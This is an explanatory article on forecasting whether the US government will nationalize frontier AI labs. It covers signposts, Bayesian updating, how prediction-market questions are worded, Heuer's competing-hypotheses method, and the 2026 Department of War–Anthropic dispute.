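# Choosing and weighing signposts in forecasts of AI lab nationalization

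## Nationalization forecasts and the evidence they watch

Nationalization is the transfer of a private business to government ownership or control. Governments have nationalized railways, banks and oil companies. Since about 2024, researchers, executives and professional forecasters have argued over whether the United States will nationalize its frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some expect a takeover within a few years, some expect the labs to stay private while working closely with the government, and others expect officials to leave them largely alone.

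The United States has never taken over a frontier AI lab, so forecasters cannot settle whether it will by counting past cases. Instead, they watch for signposts, which are observable developments, named in advance, that should change the probability of an outcome. A signpost might be an executive order, a bill or a purchase of shares. Many such developments occurred in 2026, and people who followed them closely still disagree about where they lead.

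### Who makes the forecasts and who needs them

Two of the best-known predictions came from former OpenAI researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in 2025 that by 2027 the government would be in a close partnership with the leading American lab. Alex Karp, who runs the software contractor Palantir, also said in June 2026 that he had spent six months telling other technology executives "we're going to be nationalized", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

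Fewer people have given probabilities. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Their average probability for a government-led project was 34 percent. The forecasting platform Metaculus was at 13 percent on a differently worded question.

The expectation of a takeover could itself harm the labs. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former member of a lab's technical staff, works through a scenario in which the government steadily increases its pressure on one company. A few senior researchers leave, investors start to price in political risk, and the lab struggles to raise the money for computing power it has already promised to buy, all before the government has seized any chips. The author presents this as a thought experiment,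 but it gives a lab's managers and investors a reason to care about the probability of nationalization well before any legal step.

Governments have a different problem because they depend on companies they do not fully understand. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025. Segal warns that if Washington oversteps, it could slow innovation and lead other countries to distrust American technology. Anderson-Samways and Delaney worry that overconfident claims about an imminent American project could also prompt rivals to start their own, helping to create the race that would justify the American one.

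Safety researchers need the forecasts to decide what to work on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. The research group Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), about a joint project between governments, but noted that it did not plan to continue most of that work. Such work is much more useful if governments end up running AI development than if the labs stay independent, so anyone who takes it up is implicitly betting on the outcome.

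### Three end states on one range

The forecasts are easier to compare when they use the same set of outcomes. Three outcomes are enough for most purposes. Each is an end state, meaning the situation at a stated date.

Under **nationalization**, the government takes ownership of a lab or gains the final say over what it trains and releases. For example, a law could move a lab's staff, chips and models into a national laboratory under the Department of Energy.

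Under **partnership**, labs stay private and keep the final say, but contracts, testing or shared security work tie them closely to the government. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such agreements count as partnership because the companies still decide what to build.

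Under **arm's-length relations**, the government deals with labs as it does with other private firms. A federal agency buys chatbot subscriptions through its ordinary purchasing office, and the lab follows the same consumer and tax laws as other software companies.

These are points on a continuous range of control, and the lines between them are partly a matter of choice. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the outer edge of the range and describes three stages leading to it. In the first, officials gain visibility through reporting and model testing. In the second, they gain conditional permission, which includes a say over certain risky releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development work and government priority over chips and power. The article concludes that the United States is not close to formal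 nationalization and that private ownership under heavy public obligations is more likely.

According to Anderson-Samways and Delaney's summary, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted a close partnership in which the government would control key training and deployment decisions. If the government had the final say over those decisions, the scenario would count as nationalization under the definition above, even though it is called a partnership.

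### A short timeline

- **2024:** Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- **January 2025:** President Trump scraps Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as NOTUS recounts.
- **February 2026:** In a contract dispute, the Department of War threatens Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry, and labels it a supply chain risk.
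- **April 2026:** Anthropic limits the release of its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).
- **May 2026:** The Department of War announces its classified-network agreements with eight companies.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order for voluntary government review of new models, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI firms, and Trump says the government may take stakes too.
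- **July 2026:** The administration is choosing which companies may use new models, reports Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House, described by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
- **November 2026:** The country holds midterm elections, and officials plan to name AI "national champions", according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*.
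- **December 2026:** The six signatories agree to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### How evidence changes a probability

That list could make a reader either more or less worried about a takeover. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far each item should move a forecast.

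A forecaster starts with a prior probability, the probability they assign before seeing the new evidence. It often rests on a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their participants data on 35 earlier American innovations for this purpose. The arithmetic is simplest if the forecaster then converts the probability to odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A probability of 10 percent is 10 chances against 90, or odds of 1 to 9.

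The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a development is under one end state than under another. If a certain bill would advance in 60 percent of the futures that end in nationalization and in 20 percent of those that do not, its advance has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which here is 1 divided by 4, or 25 percent.

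The same calculation works with three end states. Suppose a forecaster asks what relationship the US government will have with the leading American lab on 31 December 2030, and starts with 10 percent on nationalization, 60 percent on partnership and 30 percent on arm's-length relations. All the numbers are illustrative. The signpost is a congressional committee approving a bill that would let a federal agency block model releases. The forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which the committee approves the bill.

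| End state | Futures out of 100 | Chance of the signpost | Futures with the signpost | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10 | 60% | 6 | 25% |
| Partnership | 60 | 20% | 12 | 50% |
| Arm's-length relations | 30 | 20% | 6 | 25% |

The committee approves the bill in 24 of the 100 futures, and 6 of those 24 end in nationalization, or 25 percent again. Partnership was twice as probable as arm's-length relations before the approval and still is, because the signpost was equally likely under both.

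If the committee has not approved the bill by the date the forecaster expected, that is evidence too. The bill fails to advance in 40 percent of the nationalization futures and 80 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of one half. The odds of nationalization fall from 1:9 to 1:18, and the probability drops to a little over 5 percent. If a forecaster updates when expected events happen but not when they fail to happen on time, the forecaster's probability will tend to drift upwards.

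People can also easily get the likelihood ratio backwards. It depends on the probability of the threat or bill given the end state, but people often substitute the probability of the end state given the threat. Official threats would precede almost any takeover, but a forecaster learns little from that alone, because threats may be nearly as common in futures where the labs stay private.

### Where signposts come from

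Listing evidence in advance predates the debate about AI. Intelligence analysts use lists of warning indicators to track, for example, whether a foreign army is preparing to attack. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes twelve structured techniques. In one, *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, analysts set out competing hypotheses, list the events they would expect under each, and review the lists regularly as events occur.

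The word "signpost" also comes from assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed for the US Army. Planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and choose signposts that would warn them when one is starting to fail.

Signposts appeal partly because analysts who disagree about the conclusion can still agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. That might be useful because, at the workshop on government-led AI projects, participants' estimates barely changed after discussion. It is much less clear whether signposts make forecasts more accurate. RAND researchers found that the intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques but had made little effort to check whether the techniques improved the analysis.

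### Four questions to ask of a signpost

The method has no record of success, so much depends on the choice of signposts. A forecaster should ask of each one whether it distinguishes between the end states, how early it appears, whether people outside government can observe it, and whether it will last.

The likelihood ratio measures how well a signpost separates two end states. A development that is equally probable under every end state has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however much press coverage it gets. With three end states, the forecaster has to check each pair, because a signpost can be informative about one pair and useless for another, as the committee vote was.

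The signposts that best distinguish nationalization from other outcomes often appear late. A law transferring a lab's shares to the Treasury would be almost conclusive, but there would be little left to forecast by the time it passed. Growing military dependence on one lab's models, which The Cairo Review lists among the possible triggers for tighter control, could appear years earlier, but it is also compatible with a long and stable partnership.

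Signposts are harder to observe in this field than in most. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote about it in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. A forecaster who took the lack of public news as a sign that officials were keeping their distance would have updated in the wrong direction. When officials can act in secret, the absence of news has a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than the absence of a committee vote on the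 bill in the example above, because committee votes are normally public.

Durability also matters, because an end state is judged at a stated date and a measure that disappears before then may count for little. Biden's 2023 order included mandatory information-sharing with the federal government. A forecaster in 2024 might reasonably have read it as a step towards tighter control, but Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office.

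## What counts as nationalization in a forecast

The committee vote in the running example had a likelihood ratio of 3, but that ratio depends on how the forecaster defined nationalization. Suppose nationalization meant any legal power to stop a lab releasing a model. The bill would create that power, so the committee might approve it in 90 percent of the futures in which the power exists by 2030 and in 15 percent of the others. The ratio would be 6, and the vote would raise a prior of 10 percent to 40 percent. If nationalization meant majority ownership instead, the committee might approve a bill about releases equally often in futures with and without majority ownership. The ratio would then be 1, and the forecast would stay at 10 percent. Two people using these definitions could react differently to the same vote without noticing that they were forecasting different events.

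Forecasting platforms use a resolution text, a written rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Published forecasts of AI nationalization rely on very different resolution texts.

### Four kinds of government control

A government could own a lab's shares, direct its work, decide who may use its models, or acquire a finished model. It can do any one of these without the others.

Share ownership is the easiest to check. *COMPANYSTAKE* sets out the standard terms for bets on whether someone will take a stake in a company on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events for real money. A public announcement can be enough, some rights to buy shares later count as shares, and the bet still pays out if the buyer sells the stake afterwards. The buyer needs no say in running the company. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman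 Convergence* reports that the price of a bet on a government stake in OpenAI rose from 14 to 64 percent within days in June 2026, largely because of statements. That jump was weak evidence about control, because a government can own a tenth of a lab and leave every decision to the lab's managers. It can also get control with almost no ownership through a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions. Senator Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake is the hard case, because it counts under wording that requires at least half the shares but not under wording that requires a majority.

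A government has operational control when it can direct the lab's work, whoever owns the shares. The Defense Production Act makes the boundary of operational control hard to draw. As *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* explains, the Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Read literally, the Act would let a president direct so much computing power to one government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The result would be close to nationalization, even though no lab would change hands. In practice, a president probably could not do this without Congress or the courts.

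The US government has already exercised control over release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic cut off all customers, that its other models stayed available, and that this was the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

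For as long as the order applied, officials had overruled the company on who could use two finished models. Whether that amounts to control depends on how the forecast question is worded. Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet play money on them, has one titled *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027*. Under its terms, the government has functional control if it can override the company's leadership on the development or deployment of models. The June order seems to meet that condition, but it also seems to fall under the question's exclusion for regulatory compliance and ordinary legal enforcement. Traders would have to guess which clause the person resolving the question would apply.

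The last boundary is whether taking control of a finished model counts. Under *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, another Manifold question, taking a frontier model can count even if the company stays independent, but the government's control of the model has to be "somewhat exclusive". The organizers of the 2025 workshop on government-led projects let the company keep a copy, as long as the government could deploy its own copy freely. If a lab had to give the Pentagon a copy of its best model but kept selling the original, the case would probably fail the Manifold test and pass this part of the workshop's.

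### The 2025 workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the research organization that ran the workshop, combined two of these ideas in its definition. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* calls a project government-led if the government both decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquires the finished model.

The definition is strict enough to exclude two hypothetical cases that each meet only half of it. In the first, the White House gets daily reports on a lab's training run and can order it to stop, but never does, and the company deploys the model itself. In the second, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires companies to share a copy of any model that has certain military uses.

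Participants also had to assume that, by the end of 2035, an American developer had built the first "AIR-10" system, an AI that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold. They then gave the probability that a government-led project had built and acquired the system.

The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. The five policy experts among them had worked in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Participants first gave probabilities and reasons privately. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates, which the organizers averaged. The organizers chose this protocol partly because it does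 not require the group to agree.

The overall average was 34 percent, with professional forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40 percent. Each participant also gave a 90 percent interval, the range in which they thought the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information would fall. The average interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

Participants divided their estimates among five forms of project:

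| Form | How the government gets the model | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | It coordinates two or more labs, private or public | 14% |
| Private contractor | One private lab agrees to build it | 9% |
| Government lab | One government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | It forces one private lab to build it | 3% |

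Only 4 of the 34 percentage points are labeled nationalization, and that category is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. If the government took over a company before the final project began, the workshop's rules would count it as a "government lab". A takeover after the model was finished would not count at all, although two participants thought officials were more likely to act then, once they had seen impressive results. So 4 percent is too low as a probability of nationalization in the ordinary sense, and 34 percent is probably too high, since it includes willing contractors that might keep and sell their own copies of the model.

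The difference between a willing contractor and a compelled one is also small. A company would count as compelled only if the government legally forced it into the original contract. A lab that signed under political pressure would still count as a contractor, and so would a lab that signed freely and then had to prioritize the government's order. By that rule, if Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon's threats in February 2026 and agreed to build a model for the government, the project would probably have counted as private contracting.

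Participants mostly gave practical reasons for favoring the less coercive forms. Four thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the labs, which favors a consortium. Three thought public opinion and lobbying would make nationalization difficult, and one expected employees to resign in protest. Five said legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

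Discussion barely changed the participants' estimates. The initial estimates accounted for 90 percent of the variation between participants' final estimates (R² = 0.9). That alone doesn't show that the estimates stayed the same, because R² would be 1 if everyone had gone up by ten points. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but the changes were small on average. The average interval widened slightly, to about 50 points. The two participants with the lowest estimates became much less certain, and one of them widened their interval from 2 to 16 percent to 0 to 35 percent.

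The 34 percent therefore represents a lasting disagreement among eleven people. The organizers found only two studies supporting the accuracy of methods of this kind over such long periods. Several participants also thought the government might care less about AIR-10 than about a later, more powerful system.

### What the prediction platforms ask

The public platforms have more questions than the workshop did, and their forecasts vary more. Kalshi's contract pays out if the government has taken "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. It stood at 37 percent on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, and at 40 percent by June, according to the market-analysis site Octagon AI. Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by then, and in April the price had moved nine points and then returned.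 The rule covers any private AI company, so the takeover of a small defense software firm could trigger a payout even if every frontier lab stayed independent.

Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) is similar, but its deadline is a year earlier. The forecast was 20 percent in autumn 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23 percent in June 2026, with 111. The February threats against Anthropic came between those dates, so they seem to have had little effect on the forecast. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) was narrower, covering only the deployment of frontier AI.

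On Manifold, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers either ownership or control of a major lab. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030* lists a Manifold question that had 39 forecasters in June 2026, many more than the site's other questions on the subject. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most detailed text, with separate definitions of "hard" and "soft" nationalization. Hard nationalization requires majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control. The example given of comprehensive control is meeting most of four conditions: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, all the company's research is classified and government-owned, and the government is the only legal distributor of its products.

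| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Participation and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, from Octagon AI | Operational control of any AI company or project | End of 2029 | 40% | 419 contracts, June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Control of any AI company or project | End of 2028 | 23% | 111 forecasters, June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Formal veto over deployment | End of 2027 | 10% | 18 forecasters, June 2025 |
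| Manifold | Functional control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% | 4 traders, April 2026 |
| *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* | Ownership or control of a major lab | End of 2028 | 23% | 9 traders, September 2025 |
| Manifold, from CoinRithm | A top lab "nationalized" | 2030 | 65% | 39 forecasters, June 2026 |
| *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* | Hard nationalization of any frontier company | 1 January 2030 | 47% | 9 traders, September 2025 |
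| *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* | Soft nationalization of any frontier company | 1 January 2030 | 78% | 9 traders, September 2025 |

The effect of wording is clearest in the last two rows, which share the same site, date and deadline. Changing "hard" to "soft" adds 31 points. For OpenAI alone, it raises the figure from 21 to 49 percent. The number of companies matters nearly as much. Hard nationalization of any frontier company was at 47 percent, while the individual figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI ranged from 19 to 30 percent.

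Kalshi's later deadline explains about 8 of the 17 percentage points between its forecast and Metaculus's, assuming the risk of a takeover is the same every year. Metaculus's 23 percent chance of a takeover in the two and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2028 implies a 77 percent chance of no takeover. Over the three and a half years to Kalshi's deadline, the chance of no takeover falls to 0.77 to the power of 1.4 (3.5 divided by 2.5), or about 69 percent, so the chance of a takeover rises to 31 percent. Thin trading is a more likely cause of the remaining 9 points than the word "operational", which should if anything make the Kalshi figure lower.

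Conditions matter most when someone compares the workshop with the markets. The workshop's 34 percent applies only to futures in which an American developer builds AIR-10 first and by 2035, while the market questions have no such condition. If a forecaster gave that condition a 50 percent chance of being met, those futures would contribute 17 percentage points to an unconditional forecast. The forecaster would then need to add the chance of a government-led project in all the other futures.

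Differences between the questions don't explain all of the spread in the forecasts. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030* (2024) is another version of the soft nationalization question. In October 2025, its three forecasters gave 75 percent for any frontier company, close to Manifold's 78 percent, but only 25 percent for xAI, compared with Manifold's 56 percent. The xAI gap is as large as the one between hard and soft nationalization, so a single figure from a question with three or nine participants is weak evidence.

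Even clear resolution criteria can measure the wrong thing. *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* resolves based on whether leading news networks or the government call an event a nationalization. An administration might take over a lab but avoid the label by calling it a national champion, while news networks might apply the label to a minority government stake.

### Soft nationalization

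Cheng and Katzke proposed the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 for the ways a government can gain control over labs without taking full ownership. They expected the United States to add such measures step by step as security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They reasoned that some labs sit inside companies worth more than a trillion dollars, that shareholders would fight a takeover, and that officials could probably get what they wanted by combining milder measures. They listed possible measures ranging from reporting requirements and contracts to a full buyout.

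The idea of soft nationalization is useful because control can build up through steps that each look modest, but it is too broad to be the outcome of a forecast. Manifold's text has three categories: management, operations and finance. A lab counts as softly nationalized if the government meets any one condition in each of two categories. Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority would satisfy the management category, and mandatory security clearances for some researchers would satisfy operations.

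By that standard, much of American industry is already nationalized. Privately owned nuclear power plants have resident federal inspectors and must follow federal security rules, yet few people would call their owners nationalized. If AI becomes about as closely regulated as nuclear power, the soft nationalization forecast comes true by definition, even if the labs still make every important decision. The 78 percent on Manifold may be reasonable as a forecast of heavy regulation, but it is not evidence that traders expected a takeover.

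A broad definition of nationalization also makes signposts less useful. The June 2026 export order resembles one of Manifold's operational conditions, government approval for any foreign customer, so it would be strong evidence for soft nationalization but much weaker evidence that the government was about to decide what Anthropic trains.

### Resolution texts for the three end states

The running example needs three tests to separate a takeover from close regulation. They apply to the leading American lab on 31 December 2030. The leading lab is the company whose general AI model is judged most capable by three evaluators chosen in advance, or a successor that has most of that company's staff and models.

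- **Nationalization:** The federal government holds at least half of the lab's voting rights, or it has a standing power to decide both what frontier models the lab trains and whether the lab releases them. The power may come from a law, an order, a contract or a special share, but the lab must be unable to end it on its own.
- **Partnership:** The test for nationalization fails, and at least two of these hold: a federal agency uses the lab's frontier models on classified networks; a federal agency tests the lab's frontier models before release; the lab and the government work together to protect its models from theft. A lab also counts as a partner if the government can block its releases but does not control its training.
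- **Arm's-length relations:** Neither of the other tests is met. The government may still regulate the lab through general law, buy its products and own a minority of its shares.

If the facts are unclear, the evaluators wait 90 days and then choose the end state they think most probable. Manifold's text allows 30 days and then resolves an unclear case as "No", which would favor "No" whenever officials kept their control secret.

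Some of these choices are debatable, especially the choice not to count a veto over releases as nationalization. A lab that needs permission to sell its models has lost a good deal of independence. But it still decides what to build, and if a veto counted, the bill in the running example would be most of the outcome rather than a signpost for it.

The June 2026 order falls well short of nationalization under these texts because it covered two models and gave officials no say over training. Sanders's 50 percent stake would qualify if the shares carried votes. A lab that has one of the May 2026 classified-network agreements and submits its models for voluntary government review already meets the test for partnership. This is one reason the example starts with a 60 percent probability for that end state.

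The texts also measure something different from most of the market questions. Kalshi's contract pays out if the government takes control at any time before the deadline, whereas the end states in the texts describe the situation on one date. If the government took over a lab in 2028 and a new president gave it back in 2029, the Kalshi contract would resolve "Yes", but the lab would count as a partner or an ordinary private company at the end of 2030.

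## Developments that fit more than one outcome

Several of the most heavily reported events of 2026 do little to distinguish between the three end states. A government might pick a public fight with Anthropic if it were preparing to take over a lab, if it wanted a better deal from a partner, or if it were ready to buy from another supplier.

An event's diagnostic value for a pair of end states is how far its likelihood ratio lies from 1. A nationalization-to-partnership ratio of 3 favors nationalization as strongly as a ratio of 1/3 favors partnership. Three end states make three pairs, but two ratios are enough, because multiplying the nationalization-to-partnership ratio by the partnership-to-arm's-length ratio gives the nationalization-to-arm's-length ratio.

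A surprising event can still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 had given the blacklisting of a leading American AI company a 2 percent chance under both nationalization and partnership. The blacklisting would have surprised the forecaster, but it would not have changed the relative odds of the two outcomes, because an event shifts those odds only if it is more likely under one outcome than the other.

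### Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known method built on this idea is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He meant it to help analysts avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. His chapter on the method compares weak evidence to a fever. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill but learns little about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause a fever. Analysts often pick a likely answer and stop once they have found plenty of evidence that fits it, without noticing that most of this evidence fits the other answers too.

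The method has eight steps:

1. List the hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently. Here they are the three end states.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and expected events that have not happened.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis.
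4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete the items that do not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would change if they were wrong or deliberately misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
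8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Heuer uses invented evidence to work through the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public promise of restraint from Saddam Hussein is worthless as evidence, because he might make it whether or not he planned an attack. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be some evidence of a planned attack, because they are more likely before a retaliation. An official's assurance that nobody plans to nationalize AI is like Saddam's promise, because the official might give it whether or not such a plan existed.

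As a refinement, Heuer also suggests that the analyst can replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, but the standard version counts only the minuses and leaves out prior probabilities. Omitting the priors could matter a good deal here, because partnership starts at 60 percent in the running example and nationalization at 10.

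### Experimental tests of the method

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the few randomized tests of Heuer's method on working analysts. Fifty analysts from a British intelligence organization took part, and a random half received half a day's training in the method. The analysts were then asked which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, so the problem had a correct answer. Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent, gives a 46 percent probability that the man belonged to the Conda, the tribe with 30 percent of the population.

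Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but the results show no sign of the large improvement that would justify requiring everyone to use the method.

The analysts' written workings are more useful than their scores. Training made analysts more likely to consider diagnostic value, with 20 of the 25 trained analysts taking some account of it, compared with 8 of the untrained ones. But only 3 of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the others. This was a serious mistake because the Acanda, a tribe with 5 percent of the population, fitted about as well as the Conda on the 12 characteristics alone. A forecaster who asks only whether the news fits nationalization can make the same mistake.

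Most trained analysts ignored the rule to count only inconsistent evidence. Five followed it, and 19 added up evidence on both sides, which is arguably more sensible. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The analysts named 68 future indicators, which are effectively signposts, and 27 of these could have supported or undermined their conclusion depending on the circumstances.

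The task was artificially simple, since it supplied every hypothesis and included no unreliable sources. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method should do better on an easy problem than on a messy one, so failing on the easy one is a bad sign. That seems right for accuracy, but the method might still help a group record its reasoning or find where its members disagree.

Other tests of the method have also had unfavorable results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave after the task. The trained group's probabilities were less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more, and were slightly less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested 227 participants with evidence of varying reliability, which is closer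 to real work, and also found no advantage in coherence. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) used a criminal case with 191 law students. Students with and without the method were equally willing to look for evidence that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of those who had learned the method reported using the matrix.

Forecasters should probably borrow Heuer's habit of working across the rows of his matrix, asking how likely each event was under every end state. They should fill the cells with probabilities and combine these with a prior.

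### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop them. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

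After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. It was the first against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts.

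Officials later acted in ways that were hard to reconcile with the designation. The designation letter was dated 3 March. The next day, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, Anthropic's new Mythos model led to talks at the White House, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Meanwhile, the department continued to replace Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers.

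Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause one designation while a California judge, Rita Lin, was blocking the wider ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 27 August Lin struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. A month later the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation it had refused to pause. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models" failing during military operations.

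Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

A forecaster should split this story into at least two pieces of evidence, because Hegseth's threat to compel the company implies that the government cannot do without it, while his threat to blacklist it implies that the government thinks it can be replaced.

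A government might threaten to compel a lab as a step towards nationalization, but it might also do so as a large customer seeking better terms from a partner, and the quarrel could end with the two sides separating. If such a threat appears in 50 percent of the futures that end in nationalization, and in 40 percent each of those that end in partnership and in arm's-length relations, seeing it raises the probability of nationalization from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

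The blacklisting is not evidence for nationalization over partnership, since the government wants the lab's models in both cases. If anything, it favors arm's-length relations. The two court rulings also do little to show which outcome is more likely. They concern how far the government may go in refusing to buy from a company and punishing it, and neither settles whether a president could force a lab to train a model. Even the court that ruled for Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its own supplier.

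Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. The running example is about whichever lab leads in 2030, and a dispute with one of several comparable suppliers is weaker evidence about that lab than the same dispute with an irreplaceable supplier.

### The June order and the restriction on Fable 5

The executive order of June 2026 was a compromise. The administration withdrew a first version in late May and then released a slightly modified one. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects any licensing of frontier models and creates a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show new models to the government before release. Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and keep the results confidential. Some AI executives reportedly came to believe the government expected them to take part.

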